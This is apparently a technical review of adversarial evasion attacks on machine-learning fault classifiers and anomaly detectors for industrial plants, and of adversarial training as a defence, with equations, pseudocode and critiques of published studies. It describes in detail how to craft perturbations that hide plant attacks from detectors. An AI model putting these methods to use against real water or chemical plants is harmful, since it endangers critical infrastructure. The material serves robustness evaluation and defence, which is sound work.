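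| L∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 100% | 0.013 | 100% |
| L∞ | Iterated FGSM | 0.19 | 100% | 0.014 | 100% |
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.26 | 42% | 0.029 | 51% |

Iterated FGSM came close to Carlini–Wagner, while single-step FGSM failed about half the time. JSMA changed roughly three to four times as many pixels as necessary, so an evaluator who relies on it could greatly overestimate how many readings an attacker has to control. DeepFool also made larger changes than necessary, with L2 distances about 1.6 times Carlini–Wagner's on MNIST and five times on CIFAR in the paper's best case. A distance measured with any of these attacks shows only that a change of that size works, and a smaller one may exist.

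### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack is computed on a substitute model and then run against the target. It is the right test when the assumed attacker has suitable data but not the target's parameters. It also works on models without a usable gradient, such as a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

The choice of substitute model affects how well an attack transfers. Goodfellow and colleagues generated FGSM examples on an ordinary image network and on an adversarially trained one, then tested each set on the other network. Examples from the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, while examples from the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one. An evaluator testing a defended model should therefore try a substitute trained with the same defence as well as an undefended one.

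Transfer attacks can be much weaker than white-box attacks. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR model kept 64% accuracy against transfer attacks but only 46% against the strongest white-box attack in their tests. But in Pozdnyakov and colleagues' test on chemical-plant data, transfer and white-box attacks were equally damaging. Transfer results should be labelled as such and not used as a measure of white-box robustness.

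### Recurrent networks and discrete variables

A recurrent network such as an LSTM reads the window one time step at a time and passes an internal state hₜ to the next step. If the diagnosis depends on the final state h_T, the gradient for a reading at time t is a product along the whole chain:

∂L/∂xₜ = (∂L/∂h_T) · (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁) ⋯ (∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · (∂hₜ/∂xₜ).

Deep learning software computes this automatically, but the product can become tiny. If every link halves the gradient, a reading 31 steps before the end gets less than a billionth of the gradient of the last one. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so they still move the early reading by a full step. JSMA and Carlini–Wagner use its size, so they may change the early reading little or not at all. With a few hundred steps, the gradient can round to exactly zero, and then even PGD does not change the reading. Counting the zero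 entries in the gradient shows whether this has happened.

Some detectors carry their internal state over from one window to the next. The evaluator then has to attack the recording as a continuous sequence, because an altered reading also affects later windows.

Discrete variables need separate treatment, because rounding them back to valid states may undo the attack. If the attacker can alter the reported states of five valves, the evaluator can try all 32 combinations and run PGD on the continuous readings for each. Trying every combination becomes slow with more valves, so the evaluator has to choose plausible states another way. Zizzo and colleagues used the attacked model's predictions for the discrete values and then optimised the continuous ones. Whatever the method, the evaluator must finish by running the model on the corrected window.

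### The objective for an anomaly detector

To hide an attack from an anomaly detector, the test has to lower a score. Write s(x) for the detector's error on a window and T for its alarm threshold. The evaluator looks for a change δ such that

s(x + δ) < T and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, while the underlying fault persists.

PGD does this by subtracting the gradient step:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ − α · sign(∇ₓs(xᵏ))).

For an autoencoder A with n inputs, the score could be s(x′) = ‖x′ − A(x′)‖₂² / n. Changing x′ also changes its reconstruction A(x′), so the gradient has to include both. An evaluator who computes A(x) once and treats it as fixed will optimise the wrong quantity. If the detector accumulates errors, as with the running total C_t described earlier, the loss has to cover the entire attack, for example Σₜ max(0, C_t − limit). Lowering the average error isn't enough, because a single peak can still trigger an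 alarm. To test for false alarms, the evaluator starts with normal data and raises the score instead.

If only the detector receives false readings, the fault continues. But changing a command or a reading that reaches the PLC may also change the physical attack. Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of an attacker who closes a valve to cut off the water supply. If the adversarial change reopens the valve, the detector correctly reports normal operation because the water is no longer cut off.

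### A method for discarding harmless samples

In Perales Gómez and colleagues' methodology, the evaluator trains the detector and a set of "support models", attacks the detector, discards altered samples that have become normal, and measures the changes in the rest. The support models are separate classifiers that label each altered sample as normal or abnormal. The evaluator discards a sample if a majority of them label it normal.

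The researchers tried this on Tennessee Eastman data with an LSTM and a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN), which applies learned filters along the time axis. Both were supervised classifiers with a class for each anomaly, so the study did not test an alarm threshold. Each input contained five time steps of 52 variables. The support models were a random forest and XGBoost, both based on decision trees.

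The attack was a version of BIM that targeted the normal class, with steps of 0.005 standard deviations and up to 100 iterations. It had no separate perturbation budget, but it stopped altering each sample as soon as the detector classified it as normal. It made the 1D-CNN classify about 3.01 million of 4,000,000 abnormal samples as normal, and the LSTM 2.65 million. The support models then discarded 15% of these samples for the 1D-CNN and 10% for the LSTM.

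The researchers measured robustness as the size of the change divided by the size of the original sample:

ER = average of ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖.

They reported medians of 1.110 for the 1D-CNN and 0.601 for the LSTM and concluded that the 1D-CNN was more robust. Without the filter, both models appeared about twice as robust. CLEVER, a measure that estimates a lower limit on the change an attack needs, gave the same ranking.

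The success rates make the ranking look less clear. The attack fooled the 1D-CNN on 75% of abnormal samples and the LSTM on 66%, and after filtering, the rates were still 64% and 60%. The average change covers only successful attacks, so an evaluator with a fixed perturbation budget should also report robust accuracy at that budget.

The percentages are also hard to interpret physically. After standardisation, zero is a sensor's average, so ‖x‖ measures how far the window is from average operation. The attack could move a reading by at most 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 standard deviations. A ratio of 1.11 is therefore possible only if the original readings were typically within about 0.45 standard deviations of their averages. It does not mean the attacker more than doubled a pressure or temperature.

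The filter is also limited by its support models, which were less accurate than the detectors. Their F1-scores (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms) were 0.844 and 0.781, compared with 0.976 and 0.929 for the detectors. When both support models classify an altered sample as normal, the change may have fooled them as well. The researchers tried to reduce this risk by choosing support models that work very differently from the detectors. The filter is unnecessary under a threat model in which the attacker can falsify only the detector's copy.

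### SHAP-guided PGD on WADI

In *VAASI*, a later paper, Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2023) added a way to choose which readings to change. They tested it on a supervised LSTM that was trained on WADI and had an F1-score of 0.973. Each sample contained five time steps of 96 variables.

The attack first uses SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, to select the inputs above the 90th percentile. It then runs PGD on the continuous inputs. For discrete inputs, it copies the values from the most similar normal sample in the training data. A random forest of ten trees checks whether the result is still abnormal. If not, the attack uses the trees' decision rules to adjust more readings until most of the trees classify the sample as abnormal again.

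The researchers compared VAASI with ordinary PGD at several budgets and with Carlini–Wagner:

| Attack | Samples that fooled the detector, L2 | Average error, L2 | Samples that fooled the detector, L∞ | Average error, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 3.35% | 0.087 | 66.8% | 1.844 |
| PGD, ε = 1.0 | 49.5% | 0.721 | 92% | 17.574 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 86.25% | 0.823 | 23.34% | 0.027 |
| VAASI | 62.25% | 0.028 | 85.8% | 0.205 |

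They concluded that VAASI had the best balance between success and error. The average error reaches 17.574 even though the L∞ budget limits the change to any one reading to 1.0, so it evidently combines many readings.

The attacks were run with unequal settings. VAASI's budget was ε = 4, but 50 steps of 0.05 can move a reading by only 2.5 standard deviations, so that budget never took effect. Ordinary PGD had a much tighter limit of at most 1.0. The researchers gave Carlini–Wagner only ten iterations because it needs so much computation, which may explain why it fooled the detector on so few samples under L∞. Ordinary PGD also had an advantage, because it could produce invalid pump and valve states that a simple rule would reject.

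The results suggest that changing a small share of the inputs can hide most attacks from this detector, but compromising a few sensors may not be enough. SHAP selects different inputs for different samples, so the attacker may need access to many sensors over the course of an attack. The same reading could also need different values in overlapping windows. A stricter test would attack the whole recording using a fixed set of sensors.

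### A test with only four inputs

Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*, tested FGSM and JSMA on a simulated chlorination process. They used 120,000 records, half of them attacks, and reduced eight variables to four: water temperature, tank level, cold-water flow and cold-water pump voltage. The models classified each record separately.

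They measured performance as AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen attack record a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | No attack | FGSM | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.7425 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.4225 | 0.7025 |

Under FGSM, logistic regression did worse than guessing. Recall also fell faster than accuracy, so the attack was especially good at hiding real attacks.

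The budgets were large, however. FGSM used ε from 0.05 to 0.3 on inputs scaled between 0 and 1, so at the upper end it could move the tank level by 30% of its range. The linear example helps explain why a test like this needs larger changes. With four equally weighted inputs, FGSM moves the score by only two (√4) standard deviations of random noise, compared with 41 for 1,664 inputs.

The paper doesn't state which ε produced the AUC figures. It also gives two descriptions of JSMA. In one, the attack can change up to a fixed fraction of the inputs (0.1) by varying amounts. In the other, the fraction varies from 0.02 to 0.2. Even 0.2 of the four inputs is less than one input, so it is unclear how many readings the attack changed. The study is good evidence that both models are vulnerable, but it can't show how large a change they would withstand.

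### Settings to report and common faults

Another evaluator should be able to repeat the attack from the written report. The table lists the settings the report needs to include, with a common fault for each.

| Setting | What to report | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and loss | Targeted or untargeted, the loss function, and any alarm threshold | Counting a swap between two faults as hiding a fault |
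| Budget | Norm, ε, scaling, and the change in physical units | Setting a budget that the steps can't reach |
| Steps | Step size, number of steps, and accuracy with twice as many | Stopping while accuracy is still falling |
| Restarts | Starting points and number of runs per window | Averaging over runs instead of taking the worst |
| Constraints | Sensors altered, valid ranges, discrete states, and overlapping windows | Allowing a negative tank level or a half-open on/off valve |
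| Model | Parameters, preprocessing, and any randomness in its outputs | Leaving on the random dropout used in training |
| Data | Number of windows and how the evaluator chose them | Attacking only windows that are easy to change |

Too few steps make a model look safer than it is, while invalid readings can make it look more vulnerable, since no real attacker could send them unnoticed. Attack software doesn't necessarily prevent invalid readings. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes restricting FGSM's output to the valid range as an optional setting in CleverHans. The evaluator should apply the limits after every step, because clipping only at the end can undo a successful attack.

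Restarts need extra care when a model's outputs are random. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* notes that such a model will probably misclassify even an unaltered image at least once if it evaluates the image often enough. The evaluator should therefore run the model repeatedly on each finished adversarial window and on its original, and compare how often the model gets each one wrong.

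## Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct output on inputs that have been altered to cause errors. During training, the software computes these adversarial examples with a method such as PGD, labels each one with the diagnosis of the original window, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on them. An example that causes an error early in training may not cause one later, so the software has to keep computing new ones as the weights change.

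### The min–max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one optimisation problem inside another:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{δ ∈ S} L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a training window, yᵢ is its correct diagnosis, and S is the set of changes allowed under the threat model. The inner problem is to find the change in S that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep this worst-case loss small across the training data.

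The outer problem needs the gradient of a maximum, which sounds difficult. In practice, the software finds the worst change δᵢ*, treats it as fixed and takes an ordinary training step on the altered windows. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the update for a batch of N windows, where η is the learning rate:

θ ← θ − η · (1/N) Σᵢ ∇_θ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ*), yᵢ).

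Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which states that, for continuously differentiable functions, a step that lowers the loss at the worst-case change also lowers the maximum loss. Many networks contain functions with a kink, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, so the theorem supports the method but does not guarantee that it works. In their experiments, the worst-case loss still fell consistently during training.

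A linear model shows what this does to the weights. Suppose a positive score s = w·x + b means a fault, and let y be +1 for a fault and −1 for normal operation. The worst change within an L∞ budget of ε lowers y·s by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With the usual logistic loss, the inner maximum is therefore

log(1 + exp(−(y·s − ε‖w‖₁))).

Adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from the margin of every window. In the earlier example with 1,664 weights of ±0.01, this reduces each margin by 0.50 at ε = 0.03.

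An attacker can make some sensors useless to the model. Suppose a fault raises a tank's level by 8 mm and the attacker can shift the reading by 4 mm in either direction. The attacker can then raise a normal reading and lower a faulty one until they match, so in the worst case the level sensor doesn't help the model detect the fault. Averaging 32 readings doesn't help, because the attacker can shift all of them. A model trained against this attacker should put little weight on the sensor, even though it is informative when nobody is attacking. This is one reason adversarial training can lower clean accuracy, and the drop is likely to be largest for faults with the smallest effects on the readings.

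### One training step

A simpler objective keeps the unaltered windows in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x′), y).

The weight λ sets how much the adversarial window x′ counts relative to the original. With λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with a very large λ it approaches the min–max objective. One training step looks like this:

```
for each batch of windows X with diagnoses Y:
    D = random changes between −ε and ε
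    repeat K times:
        G = gradient of L(f(X + D), Y) with respect to D
        D = D + α · sign(G)
        clip D to between −ε and ε
        set D to 0 for every signal the attacker cannot alter
        clip X + D to each sensor's valid range
    loss = L(f(X), Y) + λ · L(f(X + D), Y)
    update the weights with the gradient of this loss
```

The inner loop changes only D, and the last line changes only the weights. With ε = 0.03, K = 10 and α = 0.0075 would be reasonable starting values. At that step size, a reading can cross its whole permitted range in eight steps. Without the constraints inside the loop, training uses the model's capacity to resist readings that no attacker could send unnoticed.

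Training software usually shuffles the windows, so the same reading can receive different changes in overlapping windows, as it can in window-by-window testing. In training, this shouldn't weaken the defence, but it may slightly reduce accuracy on unaltered data.

### Computing cost

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. With ten steps, each update therefore needs about eleven pairs of passes instead of one, and a classifier that normally trains in 20 minutes would take about 3 hours and 40 minutes. Including the unaltered windows in the loss adds roughly one more pair. The trained model has the same architecture, so its predictions take no longer.

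Image researchers have worked hard to reduce this computation. FGSM needs only one attack step, which brings the total down to two pairs of passes. Free adversarial training, which *SORA* (2026) describes, goes further by using each backward pass to compute both the gradient for the inputs, which updates the attack, and the gradient for the weights, which updates the model. It replays each batch several times, and each replay serves as one attack step. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), 30 epochs (passes through the training data) of free training with three replays were equivalent to 15 epochs of FGSM training.

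These savings matter less for plant models. Even the largest of Pozdnyakov and colleagues' classifiers is small by the standards of image recognition, and an overnight training run is usually acceptable. Operators must repeat the adversarial training whenever they update the model with newer data, but most plants still seem to have little reason to use one-step methods, given how these can fail.

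### Choosing the attack, the budget and the mix

The training attack should match the threat model. If an attacker can shift many sensors slightly, training should use PGD with an L∞ budget. If the attacker can change any three sensors by a large amount, training can pick three sensors at random for each window and perturb them with a large budget. If the attacker wants to hide faults, the training attack could push fault windows towards the "normal" diagnosis, but an untargeted attack also covers false alarms and one fault being diagnosed as another.

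Each sensor needs its own ε, for the reasons given earlier. These values can be the same for every window or vary. If they are fixed and the training data includes no clean windows, the model trains mostly on windows perturbed by about the same amount and may do badly on clean ones. Drawing ε at random between zero and the maximum for each window avoids this because the model also trains on small perturbations, but it then trains less on perturbations of the maximum size.

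A larger share of clean data, or a smaller λ, usually favours clean accuracy over robustness. No single value of λ suits every plant, so a sensible procedure is to train with several, such as 0.5, 1 and 2, plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy on validation data, and pick the value whose trade-off the operators can accept. They should look at the accuracy for each fault separately, because a one-point drop in average accuracy could come entirely from one fault that the model no longer recognises.

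### TRADES

TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), treats the trade-off more explicitly. It splits the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of windows that the model misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that are close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push across. The robust error is the sum of the two. If a model misclassifies 10% of windows without an attack and an attacker can flip another 25%, the robust error is 35%.

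The loss has a term for each part. In the version for several classes, it is

L(f(x), y) + β · max_{x′} KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)),

where p(x) is the set of probabilities that the model gives to the possible diagnoses. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities move under attack:

KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x)) = Σⱼ p(x′)ⱼ · log(p(x′)ⱼ / p(x)ⱼ).

Suppose the model gives an unaltered window a 90% probability of a fault and a 10% probability of normal operation. The divergence is 0.31 if an attack lowers the fault probability to 60%, and 1.36 if the attack lowers it to 20%. The software finds x′ by taking a few PGD steps to increase the divergence. β plays the same role as λ.

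The two losses differ on windows that the model already gets wrong. The mixed loss penalises the wrong diagnosis on both the original and the altered window, whereas the second term in TRADES penalises only the change in the model's output between them. TRADES could therefore suit fault data, where the first windows after a slow fault begins look almost exactly like normal operation. Forcing the model to diagnose these windows correctly under attack as well may harm it more than it helps.

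The second term of the TRADES loss also needs no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses this to add unlabelled data to training, after a model trained in the standard way has labelled it. Plants have plenty of unlabelled recordings, but nearly all of them show normal operation and would teach a model little about rare faults. TRADES won the final round of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, an image competition, so its advantage on plant data still needs testing.

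### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with FGSM can fail suddenly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. According to *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), accuracy against PGD drops to nearly 0% while accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that the drop can happen within one epoch.

Catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training is easy to miss because the training metrics improve when it happens. FGSM tests only one point, at the edge of the perturbation budget, so the model can learn a loss that is low there but high somewhere before it. FGSM misses this peak, while PGD finds it by taking smaller steps. A quick check is to measure the loss at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the FGSM step. If the loss is higher at these points than at the full step, the one-step attack is no longer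 useful for training.

*Fast is better than free* uses a more reliable check: running PGD on a batch of training data at intervals and stopping training if accuracy suddenly drops. In the paper's image tests with ε = 8/255, FGSM training with step sizes above 11/255 ended with 0% robust accuracy. Stopping before the collapse preserved some robustness even at those step sizes.

Other remedies change the training. GradAlign adds a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing in a similar direction throughout the permitted range, which makes the single FGSM step more reliable. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* argues that such methods can take as long as multi-step training and so lose the advantage of a one-step attack. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* varies the step size instead and claims to add negligible computation. Researchers were still working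 on the problem in 2026, when *SORA* used plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid it.

PGD is the better choice for a plant model that trains in minutes or hours. If compute limits training to one attack step, checking the model against PGD is essential.

### Robust overfitting

PGD training has a problem that develops more slowly: robust accuracy eventually starts to fall on new data while it keeps rising on the training data. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) describes this as surprising, because ordinary deep networks often suffer little from long training. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with an L2 budget of 128/255, going back to an earlier version of the model lowered the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%. The paper found that the original PGD method could match the best methods of the time with early stopping alone.

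Early stopping saves the model at regular intervals during training, attacks a validation set each time, and keeps the version with the highest robust accuracy. Clean validation accuracy is unsuitable for choosing the version because it can keep improving while robustness falls. The validation attack should use at least as many steps as the training attack.

Randomly splitting plant data puts almost identical windows in the training and validation sets, which hides overfitting, because neighbouring windows of 32 readings share 31 of them. Each simulation run, or each continuous stretch of a recording, should instead go entirely into one set. The final test needs a third set, because the software has already used the validation set to choose the model.

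More data also helps. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trained CIFAR-10 models for 400 epochs. Without extra data, the models performed best at around epochs 86 to 88. With 20 million generated images, they performed best at the end of training, and early stopping made little difference. A process simulator could similarly generate extra runs. For a physical plant with a few days of recordings, early stopping is the realistic option.

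Even on images, where researchers have studied it most, adversarial training leaves many errors. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model got fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images right under their strongest white-box attack. The 28.4% error from 2020 is for a different norm, so the two results aren't comparable. Still, the method failed on more than a quarter of attacked photographs after three years of intensive work. Generated training images have improved results since, but adversarial training is unlikely to make a plant model safe by itself.

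### Attacks outside the trained budget

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data, and the model learns to resist the changes they contain. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack.

The linear example shows how a model can be robust by one measure and weak by another. Suppose training has given every window a safety margin of 0.50, enough to withstand a shift of 0.03 standard deviations in all 1,664 readings. An attacker who controls one sensor and can move its 32 readings by three standard deviations changes the score by up to

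32 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.96,

which is nearly twice the margin. The model passes the test it trained for and fails against a single compromised sensor. Zizzo and colleagues' attacks, which often needed only one or two altered sensors, suggest that this is a practical concern.

An evaluator should test the model at the perturbation budget used in training (ε), at half of it, and at two or three times it, and then with a norm that training did not use. Accuracy should fall gradually as the budget grows. If accuracy is high at ε but lower at half of ε, the model has probably learned to recognise one particular size of change.

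### Detectors trained on JSMA samples

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tried adversarial training on Tennessee Eastman classifiers, and Ghosh and colleagues tried it on water-plant detectors. Several other industrial studies report success with it, but what they tested varies widely.

*Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a small power-system testbed with two generators and four circuit breakers. Each record has 128 features, mostly voltages, currents and phase angles, and the task is to separate attacks from harmless events. The models were a random forest and J48, a single decision tree, so the study isn't evidence about deep learning. The researchers generated adversarial examples by running JSMA on a neural network, then used them against the tree models. They assumed an insider who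 has the data and knows the features but not the detector's exact configuration.

The attack lowered the random forest's F1-score from 0.61 to 0.55 and J48's from 0.60 to 0.49. A 2020 preprint by Anthi, Williams and colleagues gives larger drops, of 16 and 20 points. The damage is clearer in recall. On unaltered data, both models caught a little over half of the attack records. At the harmful settings shown in the paper, the forest caught about a third and J48 just over a quarter. Other settings improved detection, and at one of them J48 caught 68%.

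For each model, the researchers then added a random 10% of the adversarial samples from the most damaging setting to the training data and retrained. They repeated this ten times with different samples. The random forest improved at all other JSMA settings, while J48 improved significantly at only about 30% of them. The best F1-scores were 0.76 and 0.80.

Training and testing used the same attack with different settings. The adversarial samples used for training were made from test set records, so about a tenth of the test attacks had altered, correctly labelled copies in the training data. Different settings can produce nearly the same sample. In an example record in the paper, two of the three settings changed the five listed features to identical values. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising records they had already seen. The evaluation also did not include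 new attacks generated against the retrained models. The detectors were poor even before retraining, flagging around 40% of harmless test records as attacks.

In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) instead used JSMA to make up for missing attack data. They altered records from the SWaT attack recording to produce 112,480 adversarial samples, and trained three tree-based models on these samples and 410,400 records of normal operation. They tested the models on the same SWaT attack recording and reported 95% accuracy on attack data not used during training.

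Accuracy is a poor measure here, as the researchers themselves point out, because 88% of the test records are normal.

| Model | Best accuracy | Attack records caught, of 53,900 | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 95% | 34,060 | 63% |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 95% | 31,973 | 59% |
| Random forest | 88% | 0 | 0% |

These are each model's best results. The single tree did far worse on average, detecting only 46 of 53,900 attack records. The paper's precision and recall figures are very high because they measure how well the models recognise normal records. Gradient boosting did, however, raise no false alarms on 396,019 normal records.

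The attack data were also not as new to the models as claimed, because the training samples were altered versions of records from the same recording and so closely related to the test data. The test used the original SWaT attacks, without adversarial changes, so the results don't measure resistance to evasion. Mustafa and colleagues do show that JSMA samples can help to train a detector when real attack records are missing.

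### A soft sensor that got worse in normal operation

*Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a neural network that estimates a quality variable during the growth of silicon crystals. The variable is the speed at which the machine lifts the crystal, divided by the temperature gradient where the crystal forms. The network estimates it from eight measurements, including the crystal's diameter and the heater's power.

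Their attack, HGAA, uses gradients from earlier steps to keep its direction stable. It pushes the soft sensor's estimate towards the output of a separate physics-based model, so that an operator who compares the two sees nothing odd. It takes 20 steps of 0.0025 on inputs scaled between 0 and 1, so it can move a reading by at most 5% of its range. The researchers computed the changes on a substitute network and then applied them to the soft sensor.

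They compared ordinary adversarial training with their own method, domain-adaptive adversarial training (DAAT). DAAT uses the mixed loss with equal weights for original and altered samples, and adds a second network trained to distinguish the two. The soft sensor is trained both to estimate accurately and to make the second network fail. In theory, it then relies on features that the attack does not change. The table gives the mean absolute error in thousandths, with both methods trained on HGAA samples.

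| Test data | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | DAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| HGAA | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| KGAA | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| IDAO | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| RNAA | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Ordinary adversarial training nearly tripled the error on unaltered data, to 3.4. The defended sensor was less accurate in normal operation than the undefended sensor was when attacked with HGAA.

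The defended sensor was also twice as accurate on attacked data as on clean data. This is probably because the software generated the HGAA samples once, in advance, and they tended to push the estimate in the same direction. The network could learn to correct for that push and would then overcorrect on clean data. Recomputing the attack at each step and keeping clean data in the loss should both reduce this problem.

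DAAT did much better, but its protection was still limited. Of the four test attacks, only HGAA was used in training. KGAA is HGAA's predecessor, so resistance to it is not surprising. IDAO still raised the error to more than four times its clean level. Against RNAA, DAAT barely lowered the error, from 3.2 to 3.1, and ordinary adversarial training raised it. All the test attacks were transfer attacks, so the results do not measure robustness against an attacker who has the defended sensor's parameters. The attacked test set held only 200 samples from one process.

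### Anomaly detectors have no attacks to train on

Adversarial training for a fault classifier starts with a labelled fault, alters it and keeps the label. An anomaly detector trains only on normal operation, so it has no attack records to alter. The software can still alter normal windows to raise the detector's error, but this prepares the detector for attackers who try to cause false alarms, not for those who try to hide an attack.

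One way round this is to train the detector to undo small changes. Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*, did this with an autoencoder for the simulated water network in BATADAL. The encoder, Enc, compresses a record to 18 numbers, and the decoder, Dec, restores it. For a normal record X and its adversarial version X*, the loss is

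‖X − Dec(Enc(X*))‖² + λ‖Enc(X*) − Enc(X)‖².

The first term trains the autoencoder to restore the original record from the altered one. The second keeps the compressed versions of the two records close together. This training is meant to make the autoencoder also ignore the small changes that would hide a real attack, so that the attacker needs larger ones.

The researchers compared this with sensitivity-based training, a cheaper method that replaces the adversarial record with random noise:

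‖X − Dec(Enc(X))‖ + γ‖Enc(X) − Enc(X + noise)‖.

The models were tested by running white-box PGD on the 407 attack records in the test set to bring each one below the alarm threshold. The attacker could alter all 51 features, then 75%, 50% and 25% of them, and finally a single feature, choosing the most influential features for each record. Training also used PGD, but the test attack worked in the opposite direction and had no limit on the size of the change.

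| Features the attacker can alter | Failed attacks, original | Failed attacks, adversarial training | Failed attacks, sensitivity-based | Mean change needed, original | Mean change, adversarial training | Mean change, sensitivity-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (100%) | 22.7% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 0.0123 | 0.0215 | 0.0087 |
| 37 (75%) | 24.7% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 0.0114 | 0.0082 | 0.0097 |
| 25 (50%) | 26.7% | 22.5% | 25.7% | 0.0069 | 0.0107 | 0.0104 |
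| 13 (25%) | 42.1% | 44.3% | 39.1% | 0.0018 | 0.0210 | 0.0022 |
| 1 (2%) | 60.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The mean change is the L2 distance divided by the number of features available. Neither method was consistently better. Adversarial training roughly doubled the change needed by an attacker who had every feature available, but in four of the five settings more attacks succeeded against the adversarially trained model than against the original. F1-scores on unaltered data were similar, at 0.668 for the original model, 0.678 after adversarial training and 0.656 after sensitivity-based training.

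The two measures conflict partly because the average presumably covers only successful attacks, so a weaker detector can have a higher average. A record that could be hidden from the retrained model but not from the original probably needed a large change, which raises the retrained model's average.

An attacker who can change every feature by any amount could evade detection by sending a normal record. The 23% of such attacks that failed did so because the search got stuck, so they are not evidence that the detector is robust. Attacks through a single feature "succeeded" about 39% of the time with changes close to zero. Those records were almost certainly below the threshold already, so the detector was missing them even without an attack.

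The training changes were probably also too small to matter. An automated search set the training attack's step size at 7 × 10⁻⁷ and the standard deviation of the noise at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The attacks that succeeded against the original model with all 51 features moved the record by an average L2 distance of about 0.6. Unless the training attack took a huge number of steps, the model was trained on changes thousands of times smaller than those in the later attacks. Flatscher and colleagues' mixed result is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training with changes of a realistic size.

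Another approach is to train detectors on synthetic anomalies. In *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, Madabhushi and Dewri (2025) studied detectors that predict a household's electricity use from the previous 60 readings and raise an alarm when the prediction is too far off. In the attacks they consider, an attacker switches on many high-power appliances at once to destabilise the grid. Their simplest model, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), adapted to such surges too readily. When the readings jumped by 12 kW, its predictions soon rose to match them, so the detector raised no alarm.

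During training, they changed only the latest reading in 5% of the samples, by 4 to 13 kW, and kept the true next reading as the target. They also reversed the usual sign of the change, so it lowers the prediction error instead of raising it as FGSM or PGD normally would. This replaces the min–max objective with something closer to showing the model examples of surges and training it not to follow them.

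The test used 2,000 artificial attack patterns, which added 1–100 kW to 5–100% of the readings. The figures below are averages over these patterns for the main data set.

| Model | Training | Attack readings flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Ordinary | 55% | 48% |
| MLP | FGSM | 99% | 5% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 51% | 44% |
| LSTM | FGSM | 95% | 12% |
| LSTM | BIM | 45% | 19% |
| LSTM | PGD | 56% | 39% |
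| Convolutional network with LSTM | Ordinary | 96% | 6% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | FGSM | 96% | 5% |

Adversarial training took the MLP from little better than guessing to nearly perfect. Training on FGSM examples greatly improved the LSTM, but BIM examples lowered its detection rate and PGD examples barely helped, so a stronger training attack is not necessarily better. The convolutional model was already performing so well that it had almost no room to improve. When the surges built up gradually, the FGSM-trained MLP flagged only 80% of attack readings.

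The false-alarm rates may make the detectors look better than they are. Madabhushi and Dewri set the MLP's threshold at the 80th percentile of its scores on validation data, so about one ordinary reading in five would exceed it. They also divide each score by the average of all earlier errors, so a large attack lowers the scores of the normal readings that follow. In a year without attacks, the false-alarm rate could be well above 5%.

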